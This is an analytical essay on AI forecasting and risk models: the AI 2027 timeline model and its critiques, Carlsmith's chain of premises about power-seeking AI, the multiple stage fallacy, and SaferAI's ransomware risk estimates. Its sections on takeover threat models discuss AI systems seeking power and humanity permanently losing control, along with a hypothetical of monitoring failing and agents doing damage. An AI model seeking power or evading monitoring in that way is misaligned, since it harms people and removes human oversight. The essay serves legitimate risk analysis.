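*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. The group supported it with a model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of the model started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It gave 45% weight to an accelerating curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the last, and most of the rest to a constant doubling time. It then sped up every curve to account for AI's growing contribution to research.

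In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the group's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One objection was that the accelerating curve reaches infinity after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. The 10% was also fixed in every simulation, although it was one of the model's most influential numbers. To show how little the data constrained such choices, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's results. Both fitted closely, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

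The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data. It replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. That is a fair answer to the nanosecond test. The group also defended acceleration by arguing that an AI better than humans at every coding task would succeed however long the task takes a human. Its horizon would therefore be infinite, and doublings at a constant pace never reach infinity. This is a reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't establish when acceleration starts or support the 10% figure. Lifland guessed that acceleration would become substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months.

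titotal also ran the model backwards to compare it with the past. It implied that in 2022 AI research had moved at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI, although the forecasters believed that AI had sped research up slightly. The group traced this to a bug. The program was supposed to raise the speed of research gradually from 1.1 times normal to 8.5 times. Halfway through, it used the geometric mean of those two numbers, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9.

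Fixing the bug delayed the median date by about nine months. That fix and other corrections, some suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid each critic $500. It conceded that its model had contained outright errors and that it should have given the accelerating curve more weight, but it rejected titotal's verdict that the model was "bad".

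A more complicated version of the model was supposed to begin with results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to those results, but titotal found that the code never used it. Instead, the forecasters had entered their own estimates of when AI would reach the top scores. Lifland said the fitted curve had informed these estimates, but Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the curve's 80% range. Readers of the write-up could easily have mistaken the forecasters' judgement for a calculation from data.

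The most widely shared graph had a similar problem. It showed a steep curve through METR's measurements. According to its caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. The graph also plotted one system at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest systems. Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced the curve, which was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. Members of the project still plotted new systems on the graph and described them as weak evidence for the forecast. After comparing the curve with actual simulations, Lifland agreed that it did not represent the model. A new system close to the curve was therefore little evidence of whether the model was right.

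### Later versions

In December 2025 the group released a new model with a new milestone, the automated coder. An AI reaches it when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model measures progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. One setting is how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon needs compared with the one before. According to the METR researcher, changing that setting alone can move the projected arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value.

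By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons. New measurements led him to shorten the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the threshold for an automated coder from an 80% horizon of three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four months per doubling, this revised opinion about what horizon is sufficient brings the date forward by 4 × log₂ 3, or about six months.

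In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now preferred to extrapolate uplift, the speedup that AI gives to software engineers. Extrapolating uplift removes the need to choose a time horizon, but introduces the problems of measuring productivity, including the unreliability of workers' own estimates.

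The next update relied heavily on a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

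Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches 2^0.8. The same calculation gives 1.2 for the low end of METR's range and 2.4 for the high end. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of reaching a factor of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. The group then kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. That milestone is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI.

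This procedure takes new evidence into account, but its answer comes from a small and unusual subset of simulations, produced by a model that had just predicted that evidence poorly. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge this and could not establish why their model had been wrong. They also report simpler extrapolations, most of which give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these rely on the same METR study or on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Overall, the group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

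The project's dates can't be read as one series, because the milestones and forecasters changed:

| Forecast | Milestone | Median or expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, Lifland, simpler version | superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| The same forecast after corrections | superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| December 2025, Kokotajlo | automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026, Kokotajlo | automated coder | mid-2028 |
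| November 2026, the whole group | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

### How the forecasts have done so far

Forecasters have erred in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of 8 hours by August. METR's estimate for GPT-5 that month was 2 hours 17 minutes.

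In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. By March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Cotra had started from the average trend since 2019 and adjusted only slightly for the faster recent trend.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75%. In November, the group calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Critics can cite the comparison of measurable progress and supporters the comparison of AI's contribution to research, but the two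 measure different things.

Sceptics have a mixed record too. titotal suggested that the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 might be a temporary bump, but new models stayed on the faster trend into 2026, longer than a brief bump would last. METR's original extrapolation, with a doubling every six to seven months, reached a horizon of one working month in 2030. A horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every 131 days, would reach one working month in mid-2027. That is also a projection, and its starting estimate has a very wide interval. The sceptics' claim that test results overstate performance in real work has held up better, as the results from Epoch AI and OpenAI show.

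Extrapolating the recent trend has worked fairly well over a few months and a few doublings. This doesn't settle whether AI will automate its own research in 2027, because forecasts of automation extend the trend over many more months and doublings, and also depend on thresholds that nobody has been able to test.

### The case for explicit models

The AI Futures Project argues that people can't avoid making assumptions about when powerful AI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to start law school, for example, has to act on some view of the next few years, even if they never state it. The group thinks intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone.

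The dispute with titotal supports this defence. Because the group had published its code, an outsider could find the bug, question the 10% and check the graph against actual simulations. Critics could not have found the bug if Lifland had only said "probably 2027". The corrections moved one forecaster's median by 27 months.

titotal's reply is that a complicated model can give a guess more authority than it deserves. METR's graph had 11 data points when titotal wrote, while versions of the model had nine or more adjustable numbers. Many of those numbers were personal estimates, and running thousands of simulations does not turn them into measurements. But this is mainly an objection to treating the output as a finding. An explicit model is still useful for working out which assumptions matter most, such as whether doublings get shorter, and which observations would change the forecast.

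## Multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps

Some forecasts of AI catastrophe don't extend a trend. The forecaster lists the events that would have to happen, gives each one a probability, and multiplies. For three events, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The probability that every step in a chain happens is the product of the steps' probabilities, where each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. This rule is always true, so any mistake is in the numbers people put into it.

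### Numbers that don't fit the chain

Suppose a company's monitoring of its AI agents has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If it fails, there is a 40% chance that an agent does serious damage, and otherwise a 1% chance. The probability that monitoring fails and an agent then does serious damage is 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%. The overall chance of serious damage, with or without a failure, is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 4.9%. Someone who multiplies the 10% by this overall chance instead of by the 40% gets 0.10 × 0.049, or about 0.5%, which is about one-eighth of the correct figure.

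Unconditional probabilities can also make the result too high. Suppose governments have a 60% chance of leaving AI unregulated overall, but only a 20% chance after a major accident. If the chain includes a major accident followed by continued inaction, the inaction step should use 20%, because using 60% would triple the result.

Probabilities from separate surveys can seem to belong in the same chain when they don't. The Forecasting Research Institute's 10% for a catastrophe by 2100 assumes rapid progress, so in a chain it has to be multiplied by the probability of rapid progress. Using the 23% that the institute once reported for rapid progress, which gives 2.3%, is a mistake because that figure came from an earlier survey and was a forecast of panellists' later opinions.

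### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy. It is about "APS" (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

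In 2023 Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, published their estimates for the same premises.

| Premise (by 2070, given the earlier premises) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters' median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
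| Some systems in use seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product of the six** | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| **Stated overall estimate** | about 5% | 1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but did not publish new figures for the premises, so multiplying the 2021 figures no longer gives his estimate. He had warned that the numbers were unstable. Low and high estimates for the premises produced overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

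Small changes in wording matter when people reuse these premises. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad restates them as unconditional claims and says so. This is harmless in a philosophical discussion where no one multiplies probabilities, but anyone who wants to assign probabilities to the premises has to restore the conditions. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its own claims to the premises and notes that they are not identical. Evidence for its claim that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power doesn't give a probability for the fourth premise, which also requires a trillion dollars of damage.

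### Products and direct estimates

The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their estimates for the premises. Part of the gap may come from using medians, because the product of six medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' individual products, even if every forecaster multiplied correctly. The forecasters may also have judged the later premises without fully imagining that the earlier ones had come true. The published medians aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

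The same forecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most things people can) by 2070. If AGI arrived by then, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%. Using their 80% for APS systems as the first step would double the answer, but it would be a mistake because the 6% is conditional on AGI. The 2.4% does not contradict the 1%, since it covers an extra 130 years.

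Reviewers of the report also gave estimates, ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Nine gave a figure for every premise, and eight of those gave an overall estimate close to the product of their figures. This closeness is weak evidence that their figures for the premises were sound, because they probably got the overall estimate by multiplying. The exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project. His figures multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%, partly because he thought long chains give answers that are too low.

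Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, filled in his own probabilities for the premises before looking at the original numbers. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that the result was 3%, or about 4% after raising one probability he thought he had set too low. The similarity to the original 5% is mildly reassuring, but any fault in the premises would affect both calculations.

### The multiple stage fallacy

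Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI extinction for decades, calls the misuse of such chains the "multiple stage fallacy". His main example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate. Silver put Trump's chances at about 2%, close to the 1.6% that comes from multiplying six 50% chances, but Trump won the nomination.

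In a passage quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his original beliefs about Trump. A Trump who had already won months of primaries would have been a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and so more likely to survive the remaining stages. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should make this adjustment find it hard to adjust far enough.

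People also hesitate to give probabilities close to 100%. Suppose each stage really has a 98% chance, but a cautious forecaster never goes above 90%. With six stages the forecaster gets 53% instead of 89%, and with twenty stages 12% instead of 67%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes Yudkowsky's warning that such caution can drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero. The entry adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

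Carlsmith discusses these problems and tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is only a weak check, because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave 85%, 95% and 95% for a three-step version. These multiply to 77%, and he thought even this was too low.

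Soares also objected to building the chain around catastrophe, because he thinks survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. If survival requires six things, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the probability of survival is 0.8^6, or 26%. If the same 80% steps formed a chain to catastrophe, catastrophe would have the 26% probability instead. The choice of chain can therefore decide the answer, and multiplying the probabilities doesn't show which chain describes the world better.

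A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith acknowledges that somebody might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or that systems outside his definition might seek power. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases, and he calls estimates based on the six premises lower bounds, but they are lower bounds only for someone who accepts the numbers for the premises. The 5% also excludes catastrophes in which people misuse an AI they still control, so quoting it as the total risk from AI misstates what it measures.

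Listing many routes to an outcome can also mislead. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which someone slightly overestimates the probability of each route. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance, the chance of at least one is 18%. If a forecaster who dislikes very low numbers gives each route 10%, the estimate rises to 65%.

Direct estimates are not necessarily better. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2017) describes decades of studies in which people judged two things happening together to be more likely than one of them alone. That can never be true, yet for some events people make this error in 80% or more of judgements. A direct estimate may therefore exceed a product because the forecaster has overlooked how many things must happen. When the two disagree, the forecaster should revisit both.

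### What the steps reveal

The best reason to split a forecast into steps is to show where people disagree. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, giving them a combined probability of 42% against his 21%. They were far more optimistic about the last three, giving them 0.5% against his 25%. They mostly doubted that power-seeking AI would do enormous damage and that people would then fail to stop it. Part of the gap comes from the last premise, because forecasters who agree about every event can still disagree about how bad a world run by AI would be.

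People can also reach the same total while disagreeing about the individual steps. Two reviewers each put the overall risk at 2%. One gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070, but a 95% chance of doing enormous damage if the earlier premises held. The other put these probabilities at 90% and 10%, respectively. If such systems became feasible tomorrow and nothing else changed, the first reviewer's estimate would rise to about 17%, while the second's would hardly change.

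The most optimistic reviewer's 0.00002% is also easier to assess in this form. The reviewer gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%, while the report gave each 40%, and these two differences account for most of the gap from the report's 5%. A critic can therefore focus on whether it is hard to build safe systems and whether humanity could recover from a large failure.

### Averaging before multiplying

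Suppose two experts estimate the same two-step chain. One gives the steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both multiply their numbers and get a risk of 0.09. An analyst who averages the experts' estimates for each step before multiplying gets 0.5 for both steps and reports a risk of 0.25, even though the experts agreed on 0.09.

The order matters because

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

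The covariance measures whether people who give high figures for one step also give high figures for the other. Here they give low ones, so the covariance is −0.16 and the average product is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If one expert had instead given 0.9 for both steps and the other 0.1 for both, their products would be 0.81 and 0.01, with an average of 0.41. Averaging each step before multiplying would again give 0.25, which is too low in this case.

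Averaging the experts' probabilities for each step before multiplying gives the same result as multiplying every combination of their answers and averaging the products. If one expert gives 0.9 and 0.1 for the two steps and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the four products are 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.25. Mixing answers this way makes sense if an expert's reliability on one step tells us nothing about their reliability on the other, but it makes little sense if each expert has a coherent picture of how AI will develop, because the 0.81 combines the most pessimistic part of each picture.

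### "Dissolving AI Risk"

The 2022 essay "Dissolving AI Risk" applied this kind of mixing to a survey. A health economist wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that offered prizes for arguments that changed its views on AI. The survey's 42 respondents came from online communities with a strong interest in AI risk, and 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated the probability of each step in a chain adapted from the six premises, assuming that AGI exists.

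The author then ran a simulation 5,000 times. Each run picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The essay's headline figure was 1.6%, which is the geometric mean of the odds, the same average as the log-odds method for pooling forecasts of a single event. Other ways of averaging the same survey give very different results:

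| Order of calculation | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Mix respondents' answers, multiply, then average | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Average the answers for each step, then multiply | 9.74% | 18.7% |

The simulation lowers the estimate only when combined with the geometric mean. The essay presents the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% as the effect of taking uncertainty seriously, but with arithmetic means the same comparison gives 9.74% and 9.65%, and missing answers probably explain that small difference. One very low answer can cut a product by a factor of a hundred, and no high answer can make up for it, because a probability can't exceed 100%. The geometric mean gives these tiny products a lot of weight. Removing the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question raised the headline figure from 1.6%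 to about 7%.

In the first row of the table, keeping each respondent's answers together instead of mixing them with other people's raises the arithmetic mean from about 10% to 17%. This suggests that people who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others. One critic imagined two people, one giving 10% at each of six steps and the other 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Averaging the two answers at each step before multiplying gives 2.6%, and the geometric mean of the two people's overall odds corresponds to a probability of 0.4%.

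The right average depends on what the simulated results represent. The essay treats them as worlds we might live in, and in that case the arithmetic mean is correct. According to the essay, we have a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, so the total risk can't be 1.6%. If the results represent opinions, the geometric mean is easier to defend, but most of the simulated combinations are opinions that no respondent held.

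The essay takes its method from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations, and the difference between that problem and estimating the risk of catastrophe explains much of the confusion. The average number of civilisations is a poor guide to the probability of finding any. If a coin flip decided whether the universe contains ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of finding none. If a coin flip decides whether the risk of catastrophe is 3% or 33%, however, the probability of catastrophe is the average, 18%.

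The author replied that the spread of results mattered more than any average, because a low-risk world and a high-risk world need different policies. That is a reasonable argument for researching which world we live in, but it doesn't make 1.6% the right figure for someone who has to decide before finding out.

Critics also objected that the simulation varied the numbers but kept the chain of steps almost fixed. The author had found eleven usable models of AI risk, but ten of them were Carlsmith's model, the eleventh, with reviewers' numbers substituted for his. Merging some of the steps left the headline figure largely unchanged, but every version still required all of its steps to happen. One critic expected that the same survey would have given a much higher answer if it had used a model with several routes to catastrophe, though that answer might have been too high.

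The essay's author agreed that uncertainty about the model's structure needed separate treatment, and named one important assumption, that only one AGI is ever built. If each AGI carried an independent 1.6% risk, twenty would carry a combined risk of 28%. Real systems would probably share many flaws and safeguards, so the true figure could be much lower, but the survey cannot settle this. A forecaster who is unsure which structure is right has to weight each one. If this chain, at 1.6%, and a model with several routes, at, say, 30%, get equal weight, the risk is about 16%, and nearly all of it comes from the second model, which the simulation left out.

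## Risk models that join incident data, benchmark scores and expert judgement

Carlsmith's premises and "Dissolving AI Risk" multiply numbers of a single kind, people's probabilities. Some newer models of AI risk also use counts of past attacks, survey answers and AI test scores, and turn them all into one estimate of harm. This is legitimate if the calculation meets five conditions:

1. All the inputs serve one target quantity, with a stated event, population and period.
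2. Each input has a stated link to that quantity, and there is evidence for the link. A test score of 55% says nothing about burglaries or cyberattacks until somebody shows how they change with the score.
3. The calculation allows for dependence between inputs, such as two figures that come from the same survey.
4. The error in each input carries through to the result. This includes bias as well as chance.
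5. The final figure includes an allowance for the model itself being wrong.

Statisticians have methods that meet some of these conditions. Evidence synthesis, which is common in medicine, combines studies of different designs into one estimate. With bias adjustment, the analyst corrects each study's result for its likely bias, then widens the margin of error to reflect doubt about the correction.

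Suppose workers in a large survey say that AI saves them 40% of their time, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 1 percentage point. A small trial measures a saving of 10%, with a standard error of 8 points. The usual method weights each result by one over the square of its standard error, so the survey counts 64 times as much as the trial and the combined estimate is 39.5%. But suppose earlier comparisons had shown that such surveys overstate savings by 20 points on average, give or take 15. Correcting for this lowers the survey's estimate to 20% and raises its standard error to about 15 points, and the combined estimate drops to about 12%.

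The correction requires data on how inaccurate surveys of this kind are, and METR's first trial is almost the only source of such data on AI and productivity.

Roger Cooke's "classical model" is an established method for weighting expert judgements. Experts first answer test questions, often ten or more, to which the analyst knows the answers, and they give ranges instead of single values. The analyst then gives more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should. The test questions have to be close to the real subject. An analyst studying ransomware could ask about attack figures due out next month, but it is hard to think of a comparable test for human extinction.

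### A model of ransomware

In December 2025 the AI safety organisation SaferAI published three papers on quantitative models of AI risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a test score is an input to a risk model, not its output. They also say that published estimates tend to overlook dependence between events. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

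Each of the nine models has the same form:

annual damage = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

The most fully documented model is about ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are groups of about ten criminals who get in through a flaw in a website or device, copy the company's data, encrypt the originals and demand money. The model estimates the expected damage from these attacks in dollars per year, so it meets the first condition. It covers only a narrow slice of cybercrime, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their nine slices don't add up to total cyber risk.

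They began with a baseline, the damage they would expect if AI gave attackers no real help. To estimate the number of groups, they took the 193 affiliates (criminals who rent the software) that the ransomware operation LockBit had at its peak, and guessed that there were about 700 across eight operations. They assumed that a third of these were ten-person groups, that 40% of those targeted companies of this size, that 40% both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% got in through software flaws. This leaves about 10 groups.

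The last two percentages are shares of attacks, not of groups. Treating them as shares of groups has little effect on the total, because 32 groups that each make 29% of their attacks through software flaws do about as much damage as 9 or 10 groups that make all of theirs that way. But it can understate how many groups use software flaws, which might well be all 32 rather than about 10.

Murray and colleagues had three estimates of the number of attacks attempted per year. Ten people could probably manage about 150, records of past attacks suggested 350, and a group that needed a payout every month to stay motivated would have to make 400. The researchers chose 200, giving most weight to the first estimate.

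The figure of 350 attempts per group per year came from an estimate of three or four successful attacks per person per year, or about 35 per group, and an assumption that one attempt in ten succeeds. The number of attempts therefore already depends on a success rate, and the model then multiplies it by a different one, 6.4%. Anyone who revises the success rate should also revise the number of attempts, or the model will no longer match the records of successful attacks it started from.

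The other problem is that the unit changes. LockBit had more than 2,500 victims over four years and about 190 affiliates, or roughly three victims per affiliate per year. The researchers treat an affiliate as a whole group when counting groups, but here they treat it as one person and multiply by ten to get the group's total. If an affiliate is a whole group, the same calculation gives about 33 attempts a year instead of 350. Two convicted LockBit members had each carried out at least 12 attacks in two or three years, which supports the higher figure, but people who are convicted may well be unusually active.

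The chance of success is calculated from nine steps in a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, including getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%), gaining an administrator's powers (70%) and spreading to other machines (65%). Each probability is conditional on success at the step before, so the nine can be multiplied together, which gives 6.4%. The probabilities are mostly judgements informed by industry reports, and one outside expert reviewed them.

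Damage per successful attack is about $0.8 million: $165,000 in ransom, averaged over victims who pay and victims who don't, and $650,000 in recovery costs. The recovery figure comes from a survey by the security company Sophos, which asked organisations about their most significant ransomware attack. An organisation's worst attack probably costs more than its typical one, so this self-reported figure, which makes up 80% of the total, is likely to be too high for a typical attack.

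The baseline is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

Murray and colleagues checked the ransom part of this estimate, about $20 million a year for 100 criminals, against outside data. If about 3,000 people work in the whole business and earn at the same rate, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million, which is reasonably close to the analysis firm Chainalysis's figure of $813 million for 2024. But the check tests only the product of the model's inputs, so too high a number of attempts and too low a success rate would cancel out. It also leaves out recovery costs, which are the largest part of the damage.

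### Adding AI

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real flaws in published software. Experts estimated the value of each factor in the ransomware model, assuming the criminals had an AI system that could solve a given task and every easier one. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached took part. They gave initial estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then gave final ones.

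This took so much work that the human experts covered only the ransomware model. For all nine risk models, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five specialists, such as a malware engineer and an intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values. Each run therefore reflects a single expert's view of the problem, unlike the runs of the simulation in "Dissolving AI Risk".

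The table gives the results for ransomware when Claude played the experts. The fifth row gives the products of the most likely values, as in the baseline calculation.

| | No useful AI | AI of 2025 | AI that masters both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success (product of steps) | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8m | $0.9m | $0.9m |
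| **Product of most likely values** | $102m | about $260m | about $590m |
| **Most likely result in simulation** | – | $103m | $196m |
| **5th to 95th percentile in simulation** | – | $9m to $1.7bn | $30m to $2.9bn |

The paper's figures of $102 million and $103 million aren't directly comparable, because the first is a product of most likely values and the second is the most common result of a simulation. Comparing them could make it seem that AI makes no difference. When many uncertain factors multiply, a few very large results pull up the average, while the most common result stays well below it. If both figures are products of most likely values, AI raises the damage about 2.5 times.

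The wide simulated range is a strength of the model. The top is about 200 times the bottom, so anyone who reads the whole row can see that $103 million is not a measurement. Murray and colleagues themselves advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Even this range leaves out some of the error. The human experts expected much larger increases in damage from AI than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, like the number of groups, were as much as 70% lower. The five specialists also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak confirmation at best, because they were all the same model with different instructions.

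In two of the other scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, simulated damage was lower with 2025 AI than with no AI. Claude's responses included the possibility that clumsy AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But its uncertainty ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which cut off the rare, very large losses and lowered the average. Part of the apparent benefit to defenders therefore comes from the shape of those ranges.

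The human estimates had problems too. One expert gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task. The researchers weighted all nine experts equally. They checked whether experts far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, and found that only some did. But an expert close to the average can still be wrong, and without test questions nobody knows which of the nine deserved more weight.

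### From a benchmark score to a successful attack

The weakest part of the model is the step from an AI system's benchmark score to how much the system helps an attacker. Murray and colleagues say that no objectively verifiable data connect the two, so the model relies on the experts' opinion for this step.

An earlier pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), shows how researchers get such opinions and how fragile they are. It looked at one step of an attack on a large American company, in which a crime group that has already got in with a phishing email has to create working malware. Forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

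The researchers chose five Cybench puzzles. The easiest took the fastest human team 7 minutes, and the hardest took 5.5 hours. For each puzzle, experts estimated the group's chance of success if its AI system could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. The experts had 7.5 minutes to read about the puzzle and give an estimate, 5 minutes to discuss it, and 2.5 minutes to revise their estimates.

On average, the experts thought the AI of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They thought a system that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

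These averages come from only five experts. Eleven accepted the invitation, but only seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of those because they had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts worked in two groups, which came to different views. For the second-hardest puzzle, the three experts in one group gave 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two in the other both gave 33%. The average of the five is 48%, which is not close to any expert's answer.

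The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so an AI system that can solve hard problems would help them a lot. The second group thought that puzzles are too tidy, because real malware has to work inside a messy network with many connected problems, and that using AI well is itself a rare skill. If nothing else in the attack changed, the damage would be about 2.3 times as large under the first group's estimates and about 1.3 times as large under the second's.

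Murray and colleagues call this the "inference gap" and say that building more puzzles won't close it. With a hundred times as many puzzles, both groups would learn more about what AI can solve but would still disagree about what follows for real attacks. Reporting the puzzle score as the criminals' chance of success would be a category error. The pilot study avoids this error by stating the link between the two as a judgement, but stating it that way does not provide evidence for it.

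The imaginary AI systems in the questions also differ from real ones. For the later ransomware model, the researchers ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest, mostly with an AI model's help. The best system they knew of had solved five, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. To fit this system into the risk model, they added those ranks to get 113, then added ranks from the easiest task up, stopping before the total reached 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved two of those and three much harder ones. They call the procedure imperfect, and it is hard to say whether it makes the system look more or less dangerous.

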